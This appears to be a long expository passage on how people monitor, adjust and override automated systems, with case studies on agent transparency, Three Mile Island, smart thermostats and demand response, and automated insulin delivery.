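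Each cause calls for a different intervention. If the camera is dirty, the driver should stop the manoeuvre and wipe the lens, because the car could miss a child as easily as a patch of soil. A larger safety distance would not help, because the software has no usable image to measure it from. If the picture is clear but the software mistakes the soil for paving, she needs a way to correct it, perhaps by marking the area as off limits on a screen. If the software has identified the soil but its rules allow the car to cross it, she can make the car change direction earlier for this one manoeuvre. Taking the wheel works in every case, but it takes the most effort and she learns nothing about whether the car is safe to use tomorrow.

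### Three levels of transparency

The American engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses this division to sort the information a machine should give the people who work with it. Applied to the parking car, the three levels are as follows.

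1. Current state and plan. The display shows what the machine is doing, its goal and its next actions. The car is reversing into the marked space along a line on the screen.

2. Reasoning. The display shows why the machine has chosen this plan and which constraints it has taken into account. The car will change direction at the kerb, which is the only obstacle it has registered.

3. Projection. The display shows the expected result, the chance of success and the uncertainty. The front wheel will stop 20 centimetres past the kerb, and the software has not reliably identified the ground there.

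The levels do not depend on one another, so a display can show the expected result without the reasoning. But the reasoning often allows a person to improve a plan. Chen and colleagues describe a plan that satisfies three constraints, one of which the operator knows is unimportant. Unless the display lists the constraints, she may not realise that a better plan is possible.

Much of the evidence comes from military simulations. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues summarise, students defended a base with several unmanned vehicles. A software planner suggested which vehicles to send and by which route, and the students decided which plan to use. They were best at accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones when the display showed all three levels. They took no longer to decide and reported no extra workload. In a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues,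 students again performed best with the fullest display and without extra workload, but they took longer.

Uncertainty information does not always help. Selkowitz and colleagues asked people to watch a simulated street for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for their squad. Participants understood the robot better and predicted its future state more accurately when the display included projections. Adding the uncertainty of its information brought no further improvement, and workload stayed the same throughout. A plausible reason is that participants had little use for the uncertainty information because they did not have to choose between plans or correct the robot.

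Many experiments on agent transparency don't require participants to intervene. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency had mixed but mostly favourable effects, with only two experiments recording a higher workload. Participants only monitored the machine in six of the experiments, and had to supervise it and step in when necessary in only five. Twelve experiments used students or other laypeople rather than professionals.

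### Navigators, control-room operators and drivers

In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) showed 34 professional navigators 16 traffic situations in which an automated system was steering a ship clear of collisions and shallow water. Four versions of the display differed in how much information they gave about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. According to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the design drew on observations of and interviews with 11 navigators, and five navigators helped refine it in workshops.

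The navigators had better situation awareness with more transparent displays, and their workload did not rise. Dense traffic made the situations harder to grasp, but with enough information the navigators still understood the system's reasoning well. They needed more time to understand its decisions and plans when the display also showed the reasoning. The navigators were asked to interpret the system, so the experiment does not establish whether they would have overridden it at the right moments.

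The extra time could matter a good deal at sea. In a review of transparency for autonomous ships, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) found that unsafe actions by human controllers are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Those are also the times when people have the least time to read an explanation. A sensible display would therefore show the planned course immediately and give the reasons on request.

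Transparency helped nuclear operators in some conditions but not in others. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments in a simulated control room. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and the displays showed its activity beside each component. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' review, licensed operators responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations and reported a lower workload with these displays. In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, such as starting up a cold plant, and its activities appeared on separate screens. The operators were no better at handling disturbances, and they detected fewer deviations and checked the plant less. Perhaps the extra screens drew the operators' attention away from the plant. But the third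 experiment changed both the kind of automation and the location of the information, so it is hard to know which made the difference.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, a simulator study by Wang, He and colleagues (2026), 48 drivers had to intervene when a partially automated car failed to deal with six hazards and gave no warning. In one scene, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle that was visible from about 70 metres away, or five seconds at 50 km/h. Some drivers had a plain windscreen. For others, a projection put coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, drew its planned path as a green line, or did both.

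Unlike an alarm, these displays require the driver to notice the error herself. When the car failed to detect the pedestrian, the display showed no box around him, or its green line for the planned path ran straight through where he was walking. The boxes improved drivers' awareness most, and the planned path raised their trust most. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. Each driver used only one display, so only about a dozen people tried each version.

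### Mode confusion

A person can know exactly what a machine does in each mode and still intervene wrongly because she is mistaken about which mode it is in. Engineers call this mode confusion. Geisberger and Broy define it broadly as a mismatch between the system's actual situation, status, actions and options and the user's idea of them.

One example, from the German sociologist Johannes Weyer, is the automatic windscreen wiper. In an older car, a wiper that isn't moving is off, but in a car with a rain sensor, it may be off, or it may be on and the sensor hasn't detected enough rain to start it. The lever can also mislead the driver. When she switches off the ignition, the wiper system switches off too, but the lever stays in the "on" position. When she next starts the car, she reasonably expects the wiper to work in the rain, but it stays off until she moves the lever to "off" and back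 to "on".

The wiper lever used to both control the wipers and show their state. In the newer car, it shows only what the driver last requested. Pushing the lever harder or waiting for heavier rain will not help her, and nothing she can see suggests switching off wipers that are already off. A small light with separate signals for "off", "waiting for rain" and "wiping" would prevent most of the confusion.

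The same kind of mistake may have caused a plane crash in January 1992, when an Air Inter Airbus A320 descended far too steeply towards Strasbourg and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but one of their main explanations was that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that controlled vertical speed. In that mode, the setting meant 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the rate they would have wanted. The same knob served both modes, and the display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the vertical speed.

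### Three Mile Island

The worst accident in American commercial nuclear power began with a routine fault and a misleading light. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The steam generators could no longer carry away enough heat, so the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam and the reactor shut itself down, both as designed. But the fuel goes on producing heat after a shutdown and needs cooling for a long time.

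Within seconds the pressure had fallen far enough that the valve should have closed. The control system cut power to the solenoid, the electromagnet that held the valve open, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the solenoid had power, so it went out anyway. The operators took the dark light to mean that the valve was shut, while cooling water kept escaping through it.

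About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the cooling circuit. If the operators had left them running, the core would probably have survived. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure by keeping a cushion of steam above the water. They had learned in training never to let the tank fill up, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. They concluded that there was too much water in the circuit, so they switched off one of the two emergency pumps and throttled the flow from the other.

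In fact the circuit was losing water. The open valve sat on top of the pressuriser, and as the pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and pushed water up into the tank. No instrument measured the water level around the core. Reducing the flow was reasonable given what the operators could see and what they believed about the valve, but it removed the cooling that the core needed.

The operators had other clues. The pipe behind the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so they were used to high readings there. Water from the valve collected in a drain tank, whose pressure gauge was on the back of the control panels, out of sight from their usual positions. After more than two hours, a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the relief valve and had a second valve in the same line closed. This stopped the leak, but part of the core had already been out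 of the water for some time. About half the core eventually melted. Only a small amount of radioactivity escaped, and most studies have found no measurable effect on public health.

The operators had the authority to act and had the second valve available from the start. They knew within seconds that something was wrong, but they did not know the cause, so they misjudged the effect of cutting the flow. Afterwards, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install indicators of the relief valve's actual position, or of the flow through it. A home heating display can have the same flaw. If it shows "valve 100% open" because the controller has sent that command, a resident with a jammed valve will look for the fault elsewhere. A display that shows both the command and the measured position lets the resident see when the two disagree, although the position sensor can also fail.

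### Alarm floods, false alarms and unobtrusive machines

More information alone would not have been enough at Three Mile Island, where more than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. If reading an alarm takes five seconds, reading a hundred takes over eight minutes, not counting time to think about them. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind events, according to the commission that President Carter appointed to investigate.

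In July 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before an explosion that injured 26 people. The alarms came about every two and a half seconds, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that too many of them were high priority. It also found that the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. Operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had relied on a similar signal fifteen years earlier.

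Cars can also overload their drivers, though on a smaller scale. Geisberger and Broy observe that manufacturers usually develop assistance functions separately, so a driver in a difficult situation may receive several contradictory messages. One remedy is to rank warnings by urgency and hold back those that follow from a fault the driver already knows about, but the designer has to decide beforehand which warnings are consequences. In an unforeseen accident, the system may hold back the warning that would have revealed the cause.

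False alarms cause harm more slowly. Herrmann notes that predictive maintenance systems often produce many of them at first. A plant that acted on every warning would replace many healthy pumps, but operators who learn to ignore warnings may miss a correct one. He suggests that operators can check how reliable an alarm is by letting a suspect pump run with a spare ready. This is a good test for such a pump, but it would be irresponsible to try it with a reactor's relief valve.

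Many designers would prefer people not to notice the automation. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that "transparent" has two nearly opposite meanings. A remote-controlled robot is transparent if the operator can handle distant objects as though there were no machine in between. But people who supervise a machine that makes its own decisions need to see what is happening inside it. The two aims conflict in a house, where few residents want a message every time the radiator valve moves, but someone who is freezing wants to know what the valve is doing. Herrmann proposes letting users perceive selected parts of a process and making the information they need to intervene easy to retrieve.

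A few simple status signals may help operators a lot. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) tested high-level indicators that summarise a robot's situation instead of showing the operator raw data. People using these indicators reacted faster when they had to change how much the robot did by itself, and their mental workload fell. For the heating, the indicator could be a single line reading "target reached, valve shut", with the temperature readings one tap away.

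### Explanations and unwarranted trust

People who over-trust a machine, trusting it more than its reliability warrants, miss its errors, while those who under-trust it waste effort on checking it and may override it when it is right. Explanations should bring trust closer to the machine's reliability, but they might simply make the machine more persuasive. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, drivers trusted the car most when they could see its planned path, even though the car was failing to respond to hazards.

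Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that supports both views. Participants guided a convoy while a program called RoboLeader recommended changes of route. Some received only the recommendation, some also received a reason such as "dense fog ahead", and some received the reason with the age of the report, as in "dense fog ahead, 1 hour". Those who saw the reason without its age followed the program less complacently and chose better routes, but reported trusting it less. When the age was added, complacency returned, performance fell and trust rose. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, since the fog may have lifted or thickened. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons seemed to hurt people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

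Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two kinds of explanation in an online game in which students steered a ship to avoid collisions, while an imperfect aid advised them to turn left or right. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took the traffic rules of the sea into account. The researchers compared them with participants in an earlier study, whose aid had ignored those rules. In the second experiment, half of 56 students also saw how confident the aid was in each piece of advice. A useful explanation should lead people to follow correct advice more often than wrong advice, so the difference between those two rates is a better measure of its usefulness than trust is.

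| Group | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, rules not considered | 66% | 85% | −19 |
| First experiment, rules considered and explained | 72% | 68% | 4 |
| Second experiment, no confidence score | 74.5% | 51.3% | 23.2 |
| Second experiment, with confidence score | 76.2% | 60.6% | 15.6 |

The explanation beforehand seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. The aid had changed along with the instructions, and each student saw only four pieces of wrong advice. The paper also gives two figures for how often people in the earlier study followed advice to turn left, 48 and 63 per cent. The rate in the first experiment was 61 per cent, so if the higher figure is correct, there was no increase from the earlier study.

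The confidence scores made no statistically significant difference, even when the aid was wrong. They may have varied too little to show students when the aid was unreliable. On the easiest problems, the aid was always right and displayed a confidence of 75 to 80 per cent. On the hardest, it was right in about 59 per cent of cases but still displayed 65 to 69 per cent.

How much people say they trust a machine is also a poor predictor of what they will do. In the first experiment, students' trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed the aid (a correlation of 0.45).

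The wider evidence favours transparency. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and moderately improved their speed, both in normal operation and when the automation failed. It also made people rely on the automation more, which helps only if the automation is right more often than they are. The results from the base-defence students show that explanations can help people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. When there is enough time, Herrmann suggests having employees consider what they would decide before they look at the machine's proposal.

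Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, doubt that explanations are enough if the person still only approves or rejects what a complex system proposes. They would divide the system into small units whose purpose and workings a person can easily understand. That person would set priorities and decide which units to use. In railway control, one unit might list all trains due to pass a blocked section within a certain period, and a dispatcher could check the list against the timetable. "Select the best rerouting strategy" would be too large a task for one unit because it combines many steps and trade-offs. They have worked out criteria for choosing units but have not yet built or tested any units.

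## Changing settings, thresholds and rules while the system runs

People often want an automated system that is working properly to behave differently for a while, for example to keep a room warmer for an evening. They can make such a change by adjusting a parameter, a value the controller uses, such as a target temperature, a speed limit or an alarm threshold. The control loop keeps running and uses the new value from its next reading onward.

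### A warm evening, step by step

Suppose a heating programme has a target of 21 °C until 23:00 and 17 °C for the night, and the installer lets residents choose targets between 16 and 23 °C. At 19:00 a resident asks for 25 °C until midnight. The controller checks her request against the limits and could either reject it or replace it with the nearest permitted value. Here it sets the target to 23 °C and displays "23 °C until 00:00, then 17 °C", so she knows she won't get 25 °C. The valve still opens by 50 per cent for every degree the room is below the target. The evening might go as follows.

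| Time | Room temperature | Programme's target | Target in force | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:55 | 21 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C | shut |
| 19:00 | 21 °C | 21 °C | 23 °C | 100% open |
| 20:00 | 22 °C | 21 °C | 23 °C | 50% open |
| 23:00 | 22.5 °C | 17 °C | 23 °C | 25% open |
| 00:00 | 22.5 °C | 17 °C | 17 °C | shut |

At midnight the controller cancels her setting and uses the temperature programmed for that hour. A poorly designed controller would instead go back to the 21 °C that her setting replaced and keep the house that warm all night.

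A temporary change can also end when a particular event occurs. Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling, in *Intervention and EUD*, compare temporary changes with end-user development, in which people without programming training adapt their own software. In their example, an elderly woman has a fall detector under her carpet. When her grandchildren visit and roll around on the floor, someone switches the detector off to avoid false alarms. If nobody switches it back on, her next fall may go unnoticed. A two-hour timer would help, but the family might leave after one hour, and she would then be unmonitored for the second. Herrmann and colleagues would therefore have monitoring resume when she is alone again, which requires a sensor that can reliably detect that she is alone.

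They would also limit how often a person can intervene. In their sketch, the woman can cancel a false alarm by entering a five-digit code within one minute, but only once an hour. The hourly limit seems sensible, because a second alarm soon after the first may well be real.

### When two requests conflict

One resident asks for 23 °C until 23:00, and another, who is ironing, asks for 19 °C until 22:00. If the controller follows the latest request, the room cools and the first resident has to ask again. If it takes the average, it sets 21 °C, which is the normal target, so the requests change nothing. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since the second resident can bring the target down to 19.5 °C by asking for 16 °C. Whichever rule the designer chooses, the controller should keep both requests in memory, because the first still has an hour to run when the second expires at 22:00.

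Two automatic processes can conflict in the same way. Suppose the electricity company lowers everyone's target by two degrees between 18:00 and 20:00. If the controller subtracts this from the requested 23 °C, the target is again 21 °C. The resident sees no effect and may conclude that the control is broken, unless the display shows both changes.

Herrmann and colleagues describe a household whose blinds all rise at eight in the morning. A teenager who wants to sleep in changes the setting so that they all stay down until two in the afternoon, even in the rooms of family members who rely on daylight to wake up. The simplest remedy is to limit his change to his own room. Where people share the equipment, Herrmann and colleagues want everyone affected to see the change, and in some cases to be able to alter or negotiate it.

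### Why people switch off automatic blinds

A limited change is often safer than switching the automation off, because the rest of its work continues and nobody has to remember to restart it. But people may switch it off even when they could make a smaller change. *Building automation and perceived control* (Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues, 2014) reports a five-month study of 40 Dutch offices with automatic exterior blinds. Occupants could override the blinds or turn the automatic mode off, and in most of the offices they turned it off permanently.

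People initiated 73.6 per cent of the 3,433 blind adjustments the researchers recorded. Most offices had no automation left to override, so this figure isn't an override rate. People who used manual control rated their comfort slightly lower than those who kept the automatic mode. The automation may have made people more comfortable, or those who were already uncomfortable may have been more likely to turn it off.

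In *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption*, Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues (2014) fed the observed behaviour into a simulation of the building. In the simulation, offices with manual control used about three times as much energy for heating and cooling as those that stayed in automatic mode.

In *Dynamic façades*, Luna-Navarro, Hunt and Overend (2022) used a temporary manual override for automated blinds in a test room in Cambridge. The blinds came down only after sunlight on the façade had stayed above 250 watts per square metre for 15 minutes, so that passing clouds would not set them moving. If an occupant moved the blinds by hand, the automation waited 30 minutes before resuming.

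A fixed pause like this works well for a brief need but badly for a lasting preference. According to earlier research that Luna-Navarro and colleagues review, people override automatic shading mainly to get back their view or more daylight. If an occupant raises the blinds for the view on a sunny afternoon, the blinds may come down again half an hour later. Over six hours she might have to raise them a dozen times, and she may be tempted to switch the automation off. An override that lasted until she left the room would suit her better.

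For his dissertation, *Towards Occupant-Centered Automated Façades*, de la Barra Luegmayer (2026) exposed volunteers to glass that darkened or cleared automatically. They were more likely to override it when it darkened than when it cleared. His review of earlier work found that studies that ignore overrides often overestimate energy savings. But occupants may rarely intervene. One study in his review counted only 9 interactions in a year with automated shading that occupants could override, against 661 with manual control.

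### How often people override the electricity company

The largest body of evidence on overrides comes from air conditioning. Many American electricity companies pay households to let them raise the thermostat's target temperature by a few degrees for a few hours on hot afternoons, a form of demand response. According to Google's agreement for its Nest thermostat programme, the electricity company notifies Google, whose servers then change the target in the home. The resident can override the change by turning the thermostat to another temperature.

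Most people do not override the changes made to their thermostats during demand response events. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) covers 6,389 thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. A typical event began at about three in the afternoon and lasted three hours. The override rate was 12.9 per cent, and it depended most on how often people normally changed their settings, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event and their earlier experience with such events. NRECA's *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), from the association of American rural electricity cooperatives, reports opt-out rates of 13 per cent in summer and 6 per cent in winter. Winter rates may be higher elsewhere. *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response*, a simulation based on 701 households in Quebec, estimates a winter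 rate of about 21 per cent.

How much these overrides matter to the grid is less clear. In the study of 6,389 thermostats, the share of expected savings lost to overrides was of the same order as the override rate. But *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* finds that overrides halved the savings in cooling load among 403 Californian households. After 160 minutes, they pushed demand above what it would have been without the programme. When the results were scaled up to California's single-family homes, overrides reduced the programme's value for reliability by a quarter.

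Part of the explanation is that a house stores heat. In *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty describe a programme run by Sacramento's municipal electricity company. Most air conditioners stay off in the first hour of an event, so the saving is large. Once the houses warm up to the new target temperature, the air conditioners start again. If someone overrides the event, the air conditioner has to remove all the heat that has built up since the event began. Even without overrides, demand jumps when the event ends and every house cools down at once. A change that looks harmless in one house can therefore move the peak to a later hour when it is made in thousands of houses together.

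The Sacramento programme tries to even out these effects by starting the event at different times in different homes. Its customers can always override, but some are on a tariff that adds 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events and takes off two cents at other times in summer. Running an air conditioner that draws three kilowatts costs them an extra $1.50 an hour during an event. Liddell and colleagues found that these customers saved more electricity than the others. However, the company had recruited mainly households whose bills were likely to fall anyway, so the tariff may not be the reason.

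### Colorado, August 2022

On 30 August 2022, about 22,000 customers of Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity company, lost control of their thermostats for several hours. Outdoor temperatures were in the 90s Fahrenheit (32–37 °C). According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, Tony Talarico tried to cool his partner's house and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Some customers reported 88 °F (31 °C) indoors.

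The customers had joined a voluntary programme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. Colorado Public Radio (2022) reports that Xcel had adjusted their thermostats 35 times in six years and had always let them override the change. This time a large coal-fired unit, Comanche 3, had failed unexpectedly, and the company said it had no time to give notice. The programme's public website described help on the hottest summer days but did not mention equipment failures.

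The company had a serious reason to insist. O'Connor (2026), in *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains that supply and demand on a grid must always match. If demand exceeds supply, the imbalance can damage equipment and leave large areas without power for a long time. To prevent this, companies may cut off one district after another in rolling blackouts. A living room at 26 °C is a modest sacrifice compared with having no electricity. Customers who override the setting also shift part of the burden to neighbours who never joined the programme and receive no payment.

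Liddell and colleagues estimate that cutting the load of 10,000 three-kilowatt air conditioners by a third saves 10 megawatts. On that basis, 22,000 homes would save about 22 megawatts, or 3 per cent of Comanche 3's 750-megawatt capacity. Without the lock, if 13 per cent of the households had overridden the change, perhaps 3 megawatts of that saving would have been lost at first, and considerably more if the Californian result applies. A few megawatts can matter when a grid has no reserve left, but Xcel has not shown in these reports that it needed the lock to avoid a blackout.

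The lack of notice also caused harm. In a follow-up report by Denver7, one woman describes paying $99 for a repair visit because she thought her air conditioner was broken. She later learned she was in an older Xcel programme that switches air conditioners on and off. Another customer said he had never signed up for the thermostat programme but still found his thermostat locked.

Talarico objected that he had not agreed to give up so much control. An emergency lock would be easier to defend if customers explicitly accepted it when they enrolled, and if it had a maximum indoor temperature, an end time and an exemption for people whom heat could make ill. Xcel Energy told customers on its 2026 enrolment page that they could "opt out of any event, any time", with no exception for emergencies.

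### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin damages the body over time and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. Too much can cause confusion, unconsciousness or death within hours. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* explains that an automated system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that adjusts the dose, commonly every five minutes, based on predicted glucose.

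The pump delivers a steady background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses. With nearly all systems, the patient still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. In simplified form, a pump calculates a mealtime bolus as

dose = carbohydrates / R + (glucose − target) / S − active insulin

R is the carbohydrate ratio, the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers. S is the sensitivity factor, how far one unit lowers glucose. Active insulin is what remains of earlier doses. Suppose a patient eats 60 grams of carbohydrate, her glucose is 11 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and her target is 6. With an R of 10, an S of 2.5 and one unit still active, she needs 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units.

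The last term depends on another parameter, the active insulin time, which is how long the pump counts a dose as still working. Suppose the patient took 3 units two hours ago and the pump counts them down evenly. If the active insulin time is set to three hours, 1 unit is left and the pump recommends 7 units. If it is set to two hours, nothing is left and the pump recommends 8, and if it is set to six hours, 2 units are left and the pump recommends 6. The recommendation changes although her body is the same, and she won't see the result of a wrong setting until much later.

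### What patients may change

Manufacturers differ considerably in which values they leave open and which they lock. The table compares three systems as of 2021, as described in *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People*.

| System | Glucose target (mmol/L) | Other values the patient can change in automatic mode | Values the patient cannot change in automatic mode |
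|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | 5.5, 6.1 or 6.7 | carbohydrate ratio, active insulin time | basal rates, sensitivity factor |
| Control-IQ | fixed range of 6.2–8.9, or 6.2–6.7 for sleep | basal rates, carbohydrate ratio, sensitivity factor | active insulin time (five hours) |
| CamAPS FX | 4.4 to 11.0, in steps of 0.1 | carbohydrate ratio | basal rates, active insulin time |

The MiniMed 780G calculates the locked values itself and keeps adapting them to the patient. If she could change them too, she and the program would both be correcting the same error, and it would be hard to judge either correction. Locking the values also protects her from mistakes that she would notice only hours later. The iLet system leaves the least to set. According to *Closed-loop systems*, it needs only the patient's body weight at the start, and neither she nor her doctor programmes any insulin settings.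 She announces each meal as usual-sized, smaller or larger.

The patient can make the system temporarily more cautious, for example for exercise, which usually makes the body more sensitive to insulin. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, the MiniMed 780G raises its glucose target to 8.3 mmol/L for a set time and gives no automatic boluses during that period. The CamAPS FX's Ease-off function raises the target by 2.5 mmol/L, which also gives 8.3 from the default of 5.8. It also assumes 50 per cent more sensitivity to insulin and stops delivery at a higher glucose level than usual. The patient can set Ease-off for up to 24 hours or schedule it in advance, which is useful because insulin already in the body keeps working after the function starts.

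Ease-off shows the advantage of a well-designed temporary change. The patient makes one choice, the program adjusts three related values, and the change ends without her having to remember to end it. The system also has a Boost function for the opposite need, which makes it respond up to about 35 per cent more strongly to high glucose without changing the target.

### Settings with hidden effects

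Some settings do less than their names suggest. On the CamAPS FX, a patient can set the displayed active insulin time to between two and eight hours, but this changes only the number she sees. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by European and international diabetes societies, explains that the program learns its own value and keeps using it, so changing the setting doesn't make automatic delivery more cautious. The displayed amount of active insulin also leaves out what the program delivers automatically. The patient has to turn her phone sideways to see a more realistic picture.

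When glucose is low before a meal, the MiniMed 780G may recommend a bolus of zero units. Confirming this dose still prepares the system to deliver more insulin once glucose rises.

Patients who cannot change a locked value sometimes change the data entered into the calculation instead. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* describes two pregnant women using Control-IQ, whose lowest target range was too high for them. Besides changing the settings that were open, they needed extra doses or "fake carbs", entries for carbohydrates they did not eat. With an R of 10, entering 20 grams of fake carbs produces two extra units of insulin. Like the cold cloth over the thermometer, this gives the controller false data, and the program may then keep predicting a rise in glucose that does not happen.

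Repeated fake entries suggest that the permitted range does not suit the patient, but in the records they look like meals. A doctor reading them may conclude that she eats more than she does and fail to address the unsuitable range. Making settings more adjustable does not necessarily end the practice. A user of AndroidAPS, a freely adjustable program, says in *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* that she tried changing her settings before her period without success and now enters fake carbs as well.

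AndroidAPS is one of several open-source systems that people with diabetes and their families built for themselves, years before companies sold similar ones. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a statement by Italian diabetes specialists, attributes their popularity largely to users' freedom to adjust settings and targets. But the systems lack regulatory approval, so the patient takes on more responsibility for those settings.

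### Why the pump leaves automatic mode

An automated pump can also return control to the patient without being asked. The older MiniMed 670G did this if glucose stayed above 16.7 mmol/L for an hour or above 13.9 mmol/L for three hours, or if the pump had delivered insulin at its maximum or minimum automatic rate for too long. These limits make sense because a pump that delivers its maximum for hours without effect may have a faulty sensor or a leaking tube, and continuing at that rate would not help.

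*Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a trial that used the 670G, recorded 1,194 exits from automatic mode. High glucose caused 30 per cent of them, and the time limits on maximum or minimum insulin delivery caused another 28 per cent. Patients caused only 15 per cent, by switching off automatic mode or suspending the pump, and the cause of the rest was unknown. The pump therefore often handed over to the patient when glucose was already hard to control.

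Children grew tired of an early system of this type. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reports on 71 children who started using one. They spent 78 per cent of the time in automatic mode after four weeks but 63 per cent after six months, and ten of them eventually stopped using it.

Newer systems leave automatic mode less often. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, participants spent over 94 per cent of the time in automatic mode and left it 1.2 times a week on average. The most common causes were the patient switching automatic mode off, a missing sensor calibration and an expired sensor. About a quarter of the exits happened at night, when the patient is least able to deal with them.

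Losing the automation can be dangerous even if the pump keeps working. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, an analysis of early trials, reports two cases of severe low glucose during the periods with automation. In both, the wireless connection to the pump had failed an hour earlier. The program had already stopped the insulin because it predicted low glucose, but after the failure it could no longer intervene. Exercise probably contributed in one case and an accidental overdose in the other, and both patients recovered. A patient who is about to exercise is therefore usually better off setting a temporary target than leaving automatic mode, because the program can still cut the insulin further if glucose falls.

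### Results in daily use

Doctors judge these systems mainly by time in range, the share of the day in which glucose is between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* reports that users of another system, the Omnipod 5, spent a median of 99 per cent of the time in automatic mode. Their time in range rose by a median of 16 percentage points, and the share who reached the recommended 70 per cent rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The study compared the same people before and after they started using the system, without a control group, so other changes in their care may have contributed. Users could choose their glucose target, and 61 per cent chose the lowest available, 6.1 mmol/L, which suggests that some might have chosen a lower one.

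Patients can also do well when they make fewer decisions. In the main trial of the iLet, which had over 200 participants, iLet users spent 65 per cent of the time in range, against 54 per cent for the control group. More precise information from the patient still helps. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a trial in which adolescents using the MiniMed 780G either chose one of three fixed meal sizes or counted their carbohydrates. The fixed-size group spent 73.5 per cent of the time in range, and the group that counted spent 80.3 per cent.

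A parameter change can also alter what the patient does. In *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*, young people switched to a target of 5.5 mmol/L and an active insulin time of two hours. The pump then gave more automatic corrections, but total insulin hardly changed. At the first follow-up, users entered 3.8 meals a day, down from 4.2. They may have eaten less often, or they may have entered fewer of their meals and relied more on the pump's corrections. The second possibility is a concern because a correction begins only after glucose has started to rise, whereas a bolus before the meal can prevent much of the rise.

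## Stopping a system safely

Switching a machine off also ends whatever it was doing to keep people safe. A patient can usually suspend her insulin pump for half an hour without harm, but she may develop ketoacidosis if it stays off overnight. A robot arm that loses power may drop the engine block it is holding. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway may be hit by the lorry behind it.

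Nuclear reactors are the extreme case because they need cooling even after they shut down. Just after a shutdown, the fuel still gives off 6 or 7 per cent of the heat it produced at full power. A day later it gives off about half a per cent, which is 15 megawatts in a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power supply for their cooling, and three cores melted.

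No single stopping response is safe for every robot, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by learned models. An immediate halt can be hazardous if the robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. A stop is therefore better defined by the safe state the system reaches than by the absence of power or movement. An empty arm can stop almost anywhere, but an arm holding a ladle of molten metal may first have to set it down.

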